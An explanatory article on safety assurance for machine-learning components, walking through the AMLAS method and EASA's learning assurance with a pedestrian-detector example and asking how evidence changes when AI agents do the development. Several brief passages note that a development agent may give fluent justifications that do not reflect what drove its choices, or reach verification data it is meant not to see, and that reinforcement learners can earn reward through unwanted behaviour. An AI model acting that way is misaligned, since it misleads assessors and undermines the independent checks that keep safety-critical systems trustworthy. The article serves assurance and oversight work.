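# Assuring machine-learning components built by AI agents: AMLAS, EASA learning assurance and how they might be adapted

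## What machine-learning assurance is and what changes when AI does the development

Machine-learning assurance is the work of showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a component which learned its behaviour from data is safe enough for a particular use, such as detecting pedestrians from a car or reading X-rays for signs of cancer. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, sets out a six-stage method that runs from scoping the problem to deploying the trained model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a parallel approach called learning assurance. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines this as the planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a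 learning process and that the trained component meets its requirements, including on data it has never seen. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning.

AMLAS was developed with human teams in mind. Hawkins and colleagues describe developers who choose a type of model from experience, adjust its settings and record their reasons. An AI system can now make some of those decisions itself. Such a development agent might prepare the data, write the training code, launch the runs and choose among the results. A safety assessor still needs to know whether the component is safe, but some of the evidence is different. An engineer's note on why one model beat another carries weight partly because the assessor can question the engineer. It is much less clear how much weight the same note should carry when an agent wrote it.

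### The component and a running example

An ML component is a trained model together with the software and hardware it runs on, used as one part of a larger system. EASA's term is "ML constituent", which also includes the ordinary code around the model. In a pedestrian detector, the constituent includes the code that resizes each camera frame, the neural network, the code that turns the network's output into boxes around people, and the processor that runs them.

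Hawkins and colleagues use a detector of this kind as an example in AMLAS. They start with a requirement that when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, its perception system must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions. They then refine this into requirements on the model, which must identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place specified features within 5 pixels of their true position. Both of these model thresholds are illustrations, not recommended values.

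Suppose that AI agents build this detector by training 400 candidate models and comparing them on 2,000 internal test images, which AMLAS developers keep out of training and use to judge candidates. Both numbers are invented for illustration. An accuracy of 0.93 on 2,000 images allows 140 wrong answers.

### Why nobody can trace a learned behaviour to a written requirement

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers refine requirements step by step into a design and then into code. A reviewer can ask which requirement any line of code serves, or look for the lines that implement a given requirement. If the program does the wrong thing, someone can usually find the code that causes it.

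In a neural network, no line of code means "person". The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs match labelled examples. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, argues that there is no low-level design between the requirements and the code, because the "code" is the training process plus the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. It also cites non-determinism, meaning that a system may give different outputs for the same input. That seems a weaker explanation, because a network with frozen weights will normally return the same answer for the same image every time. The problem is that nobody can tell from the requirements what it will return for the next image.

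In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. For an assessor, dropping a batch of blurred night images is therefore a design decision, much like editing the source code of ordinary software.

A second gap arises earlier, between what people want and what they manage to write down. Hawkins and colleagues call it the "semantic gap". Human drivers have a lifetime's understanding of what a pedestrian is and when one matters, so traffic law doesn't have to define it. When a component takes over the driver's perception, somebody has to write that understanding down, and the result is a figure like 0.93. That figure doesn't limit which 140 images the component gets wrong, so all of them could show children.

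Developers often rely on the data to fill in whatever the written requirements leave out. This works tolerably for common situations but badly for rare ones, which safety engineers care about most. One of AMLAS's examples is a young child crossing in front of a fast car, a scene that nobody can practicably record many times. Failures are also awkward to fix, because retraining produces a new model. If the detector fails in bright sunlight, developers can add more sunlit images and retrain it, but the new model may also behave differently in the rain.

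### Safety cases and how to draw one

No reviewer can trace the requirement into the weights, so the argument for safety has to be made another way and written out. This is the purpose of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The usual definition adds that the argument must be compelling and valid. In *Explicate ’78*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) reasonably object to that addition because a bad safety case is still a safety case, and an assessor needs a name for it before judging its quality.

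Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each kind of element its own shape and restricts how elements connect. A claim, which GSN calls a goal, can rest on other goals, on a strategy or directly on evidence. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, so it can lead only to further goals. Loops are not allowed, because no claim may support itself. A small safety case for the detector might look like this:

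| Element | Shape | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it | (top claim) |
| Context C1 | Box with rounded ends | The defined area, its range of lighting, the camera's position | G1 |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | Those requirements are the right ones for this vehicle | G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argue over each requirement in turn | G1 |
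| Goal G2 | Rectangle | Accuracy in finding people is at least 0.93 | S1 |
| Evidence Sn1 | Circle | Accuracy on the verification images | G2 |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | Features lie within 5 pixels of their true position | S1 |
| Evidence Sn2 | Circle | Position errors on the verification images | G3 |
| Goal G4 | Rectangle with a hollow diamond | The detector finds people in any pose and any lighting in C1 | S1 |

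The verification images are kept separate, and the developers never see them. The hollow diamond on G4 means that nobody has yet supported that claim, so the case is unfinished. AMLAS openly makes the same assumption as A1 and leaves its defence to the safety case for the whole vehicle. If 0.93 is the wrong threshold, the car can be dangerous even if every box below G1 is sound.

Drawing an argument in this notation does not make it true, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club states explicitly. The diagram helps people see which steps to challenge, such as whether accuracy on the verification images supports G2 if all those images come from one city.

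### Process evidence and product evidence

Sn1 and Sn2 are product evidence, which concerns the finished detector. Product evidence includes test results, mathematical proofs about the model and monitoring in service. Process evidence concerns how the developers built the detector, including who labelled the images, how they kept the test images out of training, and why they rejected one candidate and kept another.

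Some engineers come close to saying that only evidence about the product matters. *On Software Certification* argues that certification focused on the product would be more objective and lead to more dependable systems. It points out that regulators test a baby walker against a standard for the product, yet certify pacemaker software largely through generic standards for the development process.

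Testing can support only limited claims about reliability. If a component passes n independent trials without a failure, the strongest claim possible at 95% confidence is a failure rate below roughly 3/n, a standard result restated in Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). A perfect score on 2,000 images would therefore support an error rate below about 0.15%. To support one in a million, the detector would need some three million flawless trials, all representative of real use. Habli and Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS, note that many software standards respond to this limit by appealing to the quality of the process instead. They find this insufficient because showing that a team worked carefully is far from showing that the software fails less often than a given rate, and they want an explicit argument about the product to connect the two.

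Product evidence also depends on process evidence. If some verification images leaked into training, a score of 0.96 means very little, and nobody could detect the leak from the score alone. So Hawkins and colleagues call for assurance of the data and the learning process as well as the verification results, just as engineers already assure the development process for traditional software.

Aviation has the most developed version of this practice, called development assurance, in which confidence in software comes from controlling and checking each step of its development. The governing document is DO-178C, from the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. Its first version dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011. It sorts software into levels A to E by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, and sets no objectives for level E. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and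 Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, counts 71 objectives for the most critical software. For example, reviewers must check that the software requirements capture everything in the system requirements and add nothing extraneous. Rushby wrote that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements.

DO-178C is hard to apply to learned components for two reasons. The first, described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), is that aviation standards expect documents and gated phases, while machine-learning developers loop between data, training and testing. The second seems to me more fundamental. As Rushby points out, DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its own methods, and Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument behind its objectives. Learned components remove the step from requirements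 to code, and engineers have no official argument from which to work out what evidence could replace it. EASA responds by keeping requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and redirecting effort, for the learned part, towards the data, the training and its verification.

### From hand tuning to development agents

How much of the process evidence still means what it used to depends on how much of the development a machine has taken over.

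| Decision | Hand tuning | Architecture search | Development agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Person | Program, within a range a person sets | Agent |
| Hyperparameters | Person | Usually the program | Agent |
| Data preparation and training code | Person | Person | Agent |
| Choice of the final candidate | Person | Program ranks, person accepts | Agent |
| Source of the reasons | The developer | A table of scores, plus the person who set up the search | Text and logs from the agent |

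In AMLAS, people tune models by hand. A developer might choose a neural network because neural networks do well on images, then adjust its hyperparameters, which are the settings that training does not learn, such as the number of layers. This typically produces many candidate models. The team scores each on the internal test data and keeps the one that best balances requirements that may conflict. It records its reasons in a model development log.

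In architecture search, a person specifies a range of possible networks, a score and a budget, and a program trains networks from that range and selects the one that scores best. The only explanation for an individual design choice, such as using 34 layers, is that the network with it scored best. But the search program is ordinary software, and a person still prepared the data, set the limits of the search and can defend both.

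When an AI agent does the development, people are much less able to defend the choices made. The agent may relabel images, discard a batch as corrupt, rewrite the training objective or decide that 400 candidate detectors are enough. It can give a fluent reason for each step, but that reason may not reflect what produced the choice. People cannot easily solve this by reviewing the agent's work, since at half an hour per candidate, reviewing all 400 detectors would take one engineer five working weeks.

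Tan reports a trial in which an AI-written program for the geometry of an aircraft wing spar passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. This was structural engineering rather than model training, but the work is similar in that both involve writing code, running it and checking the result against a criterion.

Tan's view is that AI changes who or what produces a deliverable but not the need for evidence. The important things are the requirement, the check that stands in for it, and what happens when the check is inconclusive. In the wing-spar trial, some stress values looked favourable but lacked the supporting evidence specified in advance, so engineers had to judge those criteria. I find this view persuasive for the spar, where a sound checker can judge the geometry whoever drew it, but it applies only partly to the detector. No checker can confirm that the detector "finds every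 person". There is only a threshold and a set of 2,000 test images, a tiny sample of what the camera will see, so the rest of the confidence has to come from knowing how the detector was developed. Because nobody can check the detector completely, it also matters whether an agent needs tool qualification, the process of showing that people can rely on a development tool without checking all its output.

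## How AMLAS builds a safety case for an ML component

AMLAS divides the work of building a safety case into six stages, with 17 activities in total. The team ends each stage by filling in a safety argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with placeholders for the component's details. For example, it replaces "{ML component}" with "the pedestrian detector" and attaches its own documents as evidence. The six completed patterns make up the component's safety case.

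Hawkins and colleagues label each of the 34 input and output artefacts with one or two letters, from A for the system's safety requirements to HH for the final deployment argument. The first digit of a claim's label gives its stage, so G4.5 belongs to stage 4. The table leaves out the blank patterns and the completed arguments.

| Stage | Main inputs | Main artefacts produced | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
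| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements (A); descriptions of the environment (B), system (C) and component (D) | Safety requirements allocated to the component (E) | G1.1: the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. ML safety requirements | E | ML safety requirements (H); validation results (J) | G2.1: the model that the team develops satisfies the allocated requirements |
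| 3. Data management | H | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); development, internal test and verification data (N, O, P); data generation log (Q); data validation results (S) | G3.1: the data are sufficient |
| 4. Model learning | H, N, O | Model development log (U); model (V); internal test results (X) | G4.1: the development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Model verification | H, P, V | Verification results (Z); verification log (AA) | G5.1: the model satisfies each ML safety requirement |
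| 6. Deployment | A, B, C, V; operational scenarios (EE) | Erroneous behaviour log (DD); integration test results (FF) | G6.1: the allocated requirements still hold in the deployed system |

Teams carry out the stages alongside development and can go back to an earlier one at any point. If the detector fails in fog, they may need more foggy images (stage 3) or a better requirement (stage 2).

The argument follows a different order. G1.1 has a development half and a deployment half. In the development half, the claim that the model satisfies its requirements splits into one claim per requirement, and verification results directly support each one. The arguments about data and learning sit outside this main line. They attach to it at "assurance claim points" and give reasons to trust the data and the model.

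### From the vehicle's requirement to the model's

In Stage 1, the team decides what the rest of the vehicle needs from the component. For the pedestrian detector, this is the requirement about people at a crossing 50 metres ahead. It includes no ML technique or metric, because it would apply equally to a detector programmed by hand. How strict the requirement must be depends on the rest of the system. If the vehicle also has a radar system that finds pedestrians without machine learning, the detector's requirement can be less strict. A human driver who can take over may also justify a less strict requirement, provided the team accounts for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

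In stage 2 the team translates that requirement into terms that developers can train and test a model against. The ML safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness. Robustness means how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The detector's 0.93 accuracy and 5-pixel limit are performance requirements, while its requirements on pose and lighting concern robustness. The team then validates the requirements, either by having domain experts review them or by simulating a system that meets them. Simulation can expose a bad threshold before anyone has trained a model.

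AMLAS's first version doesn't explain where a number like 0.93 comes from. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) partly fill this gap in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using a stop-sign detector as an example. They start from how many signs a careful human driver would miss per 1,000 miles and how many signs the vehicle will meet over that distance. Each sign appears in many video frames, so the vehicle has several chances to detect it, but it must do so early enough to brake gently. From this they derive a requirement to detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so with a camera recording 30 frames a second, the detector could miss the sign in nine of roughly 180 frames. They also limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

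These figures are illustrative. In the next step, the weakest in the example, Paterson and colleagues combine all three requirements into one metric, mean average precision, and require at least 0.90. The metric depends on missed signs, false alarms and how closely the predicted box overlaps the true one, so a detector could reach 0.90 with few false alarms but too many missed signs. They warn that a single threshold can rarely represent safety, and they return to the separate requirements when choosing among models. An assessor should ask for the separate figures at verification as well.

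### Data requirements and the three data sets

The ML safety requirements now become requirements on data, of four kinds:

- Relevance: the images should come from a camera positioned as it will be on the vehicle.
- Completeness: they should cover all times of day, in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting.
- Accuracy: labels should mark each pedestrian's position in a consistent way, including people who are partly hidden.
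- Balance: no important group or condition should be badly under-represented. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients.

Accurate labels can matter as much as the model. In a study of eye disease that they also cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers had three specialists resolve their disagreements about labels instead of taking a majority vote.

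Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The stop-sign example lists six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues ask for samples of every viable one. With that many combinations, the pedestrian detector's 2,000 internal test images would average little more than one each. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, so they ask the team to find the gaps systematically and explain why they are tolerable. They claim that good data make it possible to develop a model that meets its requirements, but don't guarantee it.

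The team then builds the three data sets. Suppose the detector has 20,000 development images, the 2,000 internal test images and 1,500 verification images (the new numbers are again invented). Unlike the others, the verification images are meant to make the model fail in realistic ways, so fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians appear in them more often than they would on the road. Paterson and colleagues state that verification data need not be balanced or complete.

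The 3/n bound on a failure rate assumes that the trials represent real use, which a set of deliberately hard images does not. A detector that scores 0.94 on those images may do better on the road, or worse if the collectors overlooked a common difficulty. A claim about the failure rate in service needs a second, representative sample, which AMLAS does not explicitly require.

### Model learning and the development log

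In stage 4 the developers choose a type of model, then tune and score their candidates. Often more than one candidate meets every requirement. Suppose 31 of the 400 detectors do. If one has an accuracy of 0.961 and another has an accuracy of 0.955 but misses fewer people after dark, somebody has to decide which is safer. Hawkins and colleagues treat this as optimisation with several objectives, in which each of the best remaining candidates beats each of the others on at least one objective, and the right trade-off may differ between a city and a country road.

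A search program or an agent needs that trade-off expressed as a score. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system. They found that the fitness function, the formula that ranks candidate models, contains essential trade-off decisions, so the whole project team has to agree on it. If an agent writes the formula, it makes a safety decision, perhaps without anyone noticing.

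In the model development log, developers must document and justify all key decisions made during learning, including the choice of software tools, and explain how those decisions affect the model's performance or robustness. In one of AMLAS's sample entries, the developers set the classification threshold to keep false positives below a certain number. In another, they stopped training once the error had barely changed for ten iterations, to avoid fitting noise in the data.

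Claim G4.1, that the development of the model is sufficient, has two branches. G4.2 is the claim that the selected model meets its requirements on the internal test data, and the test results support it. G4.3 is that the development approach was sufficient, and it rests on three further claims:

- G4.5: the type of model is appropriate. The log might explain why the developers chose a neural network designed for images, and what its known weaknesses are.
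- G4.6: the parameters are appropriate. The log should give the reasoning behind the settings, such as the classification threshold, and how the developers tuned them.
- G4.7: the development process is appropriate. This covers the decisions made in each round of training, the model's architecture and the tools.

All three rely on the log alone, without a second source such as an independent repetition of the search or an interview with the developers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) acknowledge in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, that the learning argument relies heavily on the developers' own testing and on well-documented, justified decisions.

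AMLAS also doesn't define "appropriate" or "key" in this rule, so the developers largely decide which of their choices need a justification. A complete table of 400 settings and scores documents the search very well, but it doesn't show why the developers searched that range of models or why the score was a good measure of safety.

### Verification and independence

Stage 5 takes the selected model, the ML safety requirements and the verification data, and requires at least one verification activity for each requirement. The team can use tests, formal verification (mathematical proof that the model has a stated property) or both.

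Suppose the chosen detector gets 1,410 of the 1,500 verification images right, an accuracy of 0.94, which meets the performance requirement. But 200 of those images show people at dusk, and the detector gets 28 of them wrong, an accuracy of 0.86. The robustness requirement applies the 0.93 threshold across the whole range of lighting, which allows only 14 errors at dusk. The detector therefore fails, and the team has to go back, probably to stage 3 for more dusk images. The verifiers can tell the developers that dusk is the problem without showing them the 28 images. If the developers saw those images, they could find a model that handles them but still fails on other people at dusk. AMLAS therefore hides all information about the verification data from the developers, a rule that is harder to enforce against an agent with broad access to files.

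Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving a network's answer is stable when the pixel values of one image change by less than 0.06 reveals little about how the network behaves in rain. Paterson and colleagues use a tool called DeepCert to express the change as an amount of fog instead. In their example, the stop-sign detector falls below its threshold once fog passes 0.5 on the tool's scale, so the team must argue that real fog stays below that level. Such guarantees apply only to the images in the verification set, and formal methods cannot yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial products.

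AMLAS states that "all verification activities shall be sufficiently independent from the development activities." A separate claim in the argument pattern, G5.2, is that the team followed this rule, and the verification log is the evidence for it. The log must include the measures the team took to keep the verification data from the developers.

Note 31 advises that verification should be independent of development in proportion to the criticality of the model. For the least critical models, the verification data might simply come from different hospitals than the development data. A more critical model may need verifiers from a separate team or a separate organisation. If the detector is used on a low-speed delivery robot, images from another city and a second team in the same company might be enough, while a car that drives itself at 50 mph would call for an outside organisation.

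AMLAS's notes are advice, however, and only its "shall" statements are required. Note 31 has no table of levels like DO-178C's A to E, so two assessors could reasonably reach different answers for the same detector. It covers separation between data sets and between engineers, but gives no guidance for cases where the builder and the verifier are different teams that both rely on the same AI model.

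### Deployment and life in service

In Stage 6, the team puts the model on its real hardware, connects it to the vehicle's other systems and tests the result in defined scenarios. The team also predicts how the model might go wrong and designs the vehicle to cope with those errors. In one of AMLAS's examples, a pedestrian detector that needs 80% accuracy cannot achieve it on every frame, so the vehicle uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. If each frame were right 80% of the time and errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same light, so a detector that misses the person once will often miss them again. The real gain could be much smaller, and the team should measure it.

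The 2025 version makes a practical improvement by reorganising this stage around a log of deployment assumptions about things such as the sensors, processor and software libraries. If the vehicle's processor needs a compressed version of the network, Paterson and colleagues have the team rerun the verification on that processor. Anyone comparing two safety cases should check which version each follows, because some artefact letters have changed. DD, for example, was the erroneous behaviour log in 2021 and is the deployment assumptions log in 2025.

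### Reinforcement learning and the limits of the method's scope

AMLAS was written chiefly for offline supervised learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples and then freeze it. It suits a detector of this kind, whoever trains it. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with such conventional components and not with generative AI. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) argues that existing assurance approaches transfer poorly to newer driving models that take instructions.

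Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, has no fixed set of labelled examples to specify. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptation called AMLAS-RL. It replaces the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and the verification plan stays hidden from the developers. The four data properties still apply, but mostly to the simulator that generates the experience. The reward function goes into the development log, because a system can earn a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted.

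The method has been tried on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

| Measure | Internal tests (1,000 trials) | General verification (500 trials) | Starting near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
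| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests and the general verification, then failed when the verifiers deliberately started it close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3. This shows why verifiers should look for conditions in which a component might fail. However, the 60.2% success rate, measured against a threshold of 60%, has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the vehicle's true success rate could easily be below 60%. The drop to 57.6% could be chance too. The rise in time spent in unsafe zones is more striking, but the table gives averages, and an average of 15.94 doesn't show that no single mission exceeded 20. A safety case should state how confident the team is that each threshold holds, for every mission if the requirement demands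 it.

### What the documented uses show

The most informative use of AMLAS for the pedestrian detector is SMIRK, a braking system that Borg and colleagues built to run in an industry-grade simulator. They published its code and complete safety case, and believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not create it. The safety case was large even though they restricted SMIRK to a minimal operational design domain. They also found that a simulator limits how far developers can trust the negative examples, the images meant to teach a model what is not a pedestrian, and that engineers needed internal training to interpret object detection results.

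Paterson and colleagues describe several other uses of AMLAS. For the AI Clinician, which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, the hard part was stages 1 and 2, in which clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe. The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, so AMLAS had been used beyond supervised learning before AMLAS-RL appeared. Another team applied the whole method to satellite-based wildfire alerts, organising the argument around missed fires and false alarms. Imrie and colleagues note that a safety case for the Quanser QCar, a small autonomous vehicle, used only three of the stages, and only after the component had been built.

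A tool for diagnosing prostate cancer provides the most useful evidence because it is in clinical use. Deployment revealed hazards that the first pass through AMLAS had missed, including a case where the tool classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the diseased tissue. The team had to return to stage 1 and reopen the hazard analysis.

These projects show that competent teams can follow AMLAS and produce a reviewable argument, but not that components with an AMLAS safety case fail less often than others. Paterson and colleagues describe the published studies as some evidence of the method's applicability and say that research on its effectiveness continues.

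AMLAS has also influenced official guidance. Manufacturers read the English health service's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* alongside AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues also list defence and automotive guidance.

### Criticisms and replies

The main complaints about AMLAS in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) are that the evidence it asks for is complex and expensive to produce, that it concentrates on development and does not fully handle systems that learn or adapt in service, and that teams must do most of the work by hand with little tool support. The paper proposes a competing framework, but its complaints are mostly fair.

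SMIRK supports the complaint about the effort AMLAS takes, since a deliberately tiny problem still produced a large safety case. The method's home page at York, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offers a prototype tool for Microsoft Visio that guides users through the activities and assembles the safety case. In August 2026 the available version was still the first, from May 2022. Paterson and colleagues list practical toolsets as future work. AI agents could now write much of the paperwork, which would save people work, but a log that took no effort to write is weaker evidence that anyone thought carefully.

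The complaint about design time is only partly right, because even the 2021 version required monitoring in service. The 2025 version also includes a claim that the team will manage any violated assumptions throughout the component's life. But Paterson and colleagues say they still plan to add continuous assurance, and neither version deals properly with a model that keeps learning after release.

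Monitoring is also harder than AMLAS's examples suggest. In one, a car hands control back to the driver when the light drops below a set level. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the operational design domain, which a light sensor can sometimes detect, from inputs inside it that the model handles badly because of insufficient data or inadequate training. A person crouching in bright sunlight could belong to the second group, and the light sensor would not detect the problem.

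Paterson and colleagues, who originated AMLAS, acknowledge that they do not yet know how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, or how to justify their data requirements from a safety perspective. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) survey the first problem in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and warn that traditional approaches may not apply well. AMLAS also covers only the component, so Paterson and colleagues insist that teams combine it with guidance for the whole system, such as the automotive standard ISO 21448, which addresses hazards that arise even without a malfunction.

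## How EASA's learning assurance works

While AMLAS starts from a single component, EASA starts from the whole aircraft, which it already certifies through development assurance, and adds learning assurance for the parts whose behaviour comes from data. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper divides this into numbered objectives, most with a suggested way to comply. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, has to meet the objectives and produce the evidence. Most of the objectives can also be applied to a car's pedestrian detector without much trouble, although EASA does not review cars.

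### Why aviation's V became a W

Aviation engineers draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements for the aircraft, through requirements for each system, to code at the bottom. The right arm goes back up, and at each level engineers verify what they built against the requirements at the same level on the left.

Learned components don't fit the V near the bottom, where no written design connects the requirements to the weights. They also undermine structural coverage, a standard check on the way up. Structural coverage is the share of the code that tests have run, and engineers measure it because code that no requirements-based test runs may do something nobody asked for. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. One photograph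 of an empty road could therefore give 100% coverage.

EASA worked out a replacement with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, in two joint projects called CoDANN. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020, used a camera-based landing system as its example and produced the W-shaped process. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that spots other aircraft. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the first project mostly treated performance in the abstract, so the second examined the computers used to train a network and the different ones that run it in flight.

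The second V is there because engineers train a network on powerful machines, then convert and compress it for a small onboard processor, and any of those changes can alter its outputs. The applicant therefore verifies the model once after training and again after conversion. Training sits at the first low point of the W and implementation at the second.

| Step | Objectives | For the detector |
|---|---|---|
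| Requirements allocated to the ML constituent | DA-02 to DA-09 | Write down the 0.93 accuracy, the 5-pixel limit and the conditions of use |
| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Collect, label, prepare and split the images |
| Learning process management | LM-01 to LM-04 | Choose the model family, loss function, metrics and training machines |
| Model training | LM-05 to LM-07 | Train candidates and compare them |
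| Learning process verification | LM-08 to LM-15 | Score the chosen model on the test images and probe its weak spots |
| Model implementation | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Convert the model for the car's processor |
| Inference model verification and integration | IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Repeat the tests on the converted model, then connect the camera |
| Independent data and learning verification | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | Check that the earlier checks were complete |
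| Requirements verification | DA-10 | Verify every requirement on the constituent in the finished system |

Conventional system engineering covers the first and last rows. Under objective DA-01, the applicant starts by writing a plan for the whole process.

### The operational design domain

EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain applies to the whole system and would cover the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may drive. The operational design domain (ODD) refines this for the constituent. Under DA-03 the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces them to any corresponding parameters in the operational domain. Some parameters appear only in the ODD, such as image brightness or the blur from a vibrating camera.

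The ODD's ranges need not match those of the operational domain. If the detector meets its requirements only above a certain light level, the applicant can make that level the ODD's lower limit, even though the car also drives in the dark. This limit is then a derived requirement, and DA-08 obliges the applicant to pass it to whoever assesses the safety of the whole system, who must decide what else will detect pedestrians at night. The ODD is occasionally wider than the operational domain, because training on heavier rain than the car will encounter may improve the model's performance in the heaviest rain it does encounter. Ranges can also depend on each other, so the detector might have to cope with dense fog at noon but only light fog at dusk.

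mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the draft Issue 03, reports that EASA treats these domains as a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant shows that an output arose inside declared limits instead of tracing it to a written rule. This approach depends heavily on the list of parameters. Experts review the list under DA-07, but if none of them thinks of people carrying umbrellas, later steps may not test for them.

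### Data objectives and the difficulty of measuring completeness

Under DA-04, the applicant sets data quality requirements. These overlap with AMLAS's four properties and also cover the data's origin, protection from corruption and traceability. EASA expects an unbroken trail of reproducible operations from each data set back to its source. If an agent deletes a batch of blurred night images, the trail should include that deletion. EASA accepts both manual and automated labelling if the labels meet the requirements.

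DM-06 then splits the data into three sets, which EASA names differently from AMLAS. EASA's training set serves the main purpose of AMLAS's development data, its validation set is for comparing candidates, like the internal test data, and its test set corresponds to the verification data. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. Two consecutive frames of the same pedestrian count as different data points, so this rule still allows nearly identical data in the training and test sets. At low criticality, EASA may tolerate some overlap.

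AMLAS verifiers deliberately choose difficult images for their verification data, whereas EASA wants a test set that covers the whole ODD and represents it fairly, with difficult cases in separate robustness tests. EASA's approach suits claims about failure rates better. However, if the detector fails on dusk images and the team collects more data, EASA warns that repeating the process may invalidate the test set, and the team may need a new one.

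To judge completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the data points in each. The six features of AMLAS's stop-sign example would make more boxes than the detector's 1,500 test images could fill. For the performance of the trained model, EASA has the more attainable target of covering all pairs of ODD parameters. If this means every pairing of levels from two different features, the same six features give only 183 pairs, and each pair would appear in about 123 of the 1,500 images on average. The tests would then include rain at dusk and glare with fog, but they would not be guaranteed to include rain, dusk and glare together.

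EASA commissioned a two-year study, MLEAP, to find out which methods work in practice. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out and reported in May 2024. They used three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reviewed more than 80 references in *MLEAP* and identified over fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative.

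None of the methods the team tried could isolate even some of those factors. Most were designed for another purpose, and all gave what the team calls "fuzzy" information that needed careful expert analysis. Methods for tables of numbers and for images gave usable results, but the experiments on speech did not. One technique reduces a data set to two or three dimensions and plots it, so that a person can look for empty patches. Such a plot might show that the detector's data set has few dark images. It would be much less likely to show that the images include nobody in a wheelchair, because that difference involves so few pixels.

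Galibert and colleagues recommend using the ODD to decide in advance which data to collect, and the trained model's errors to find which data are still missing. This is sensible advice, but it means that an applicant cannot rely on a tool's score to show that the data are complete, and an assessor has to review a judgement instead of checking a number.

### Generalisation bounds

Before training, the applicant records its main choices under LM-02, including the model family, the loss function and its link to the performance metrics, the hyperparameters, and the expected scores on all three data sets. An applicant that wants credit for the training environment, meaning that it relies on that environment to produce a sound model, must qualify the environment under LM-03. Bezzecchi and colleagues say applicants are better off relying on the environment as little as possible and concentrating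 on the frozen model.

Under LM-04, one of the hardest objectives, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". These are limits on the generalisation gap, which EASA defines as the difference between the model's error on the training data and its expected error in operation. Under such a bound, the gap is smaller than some ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

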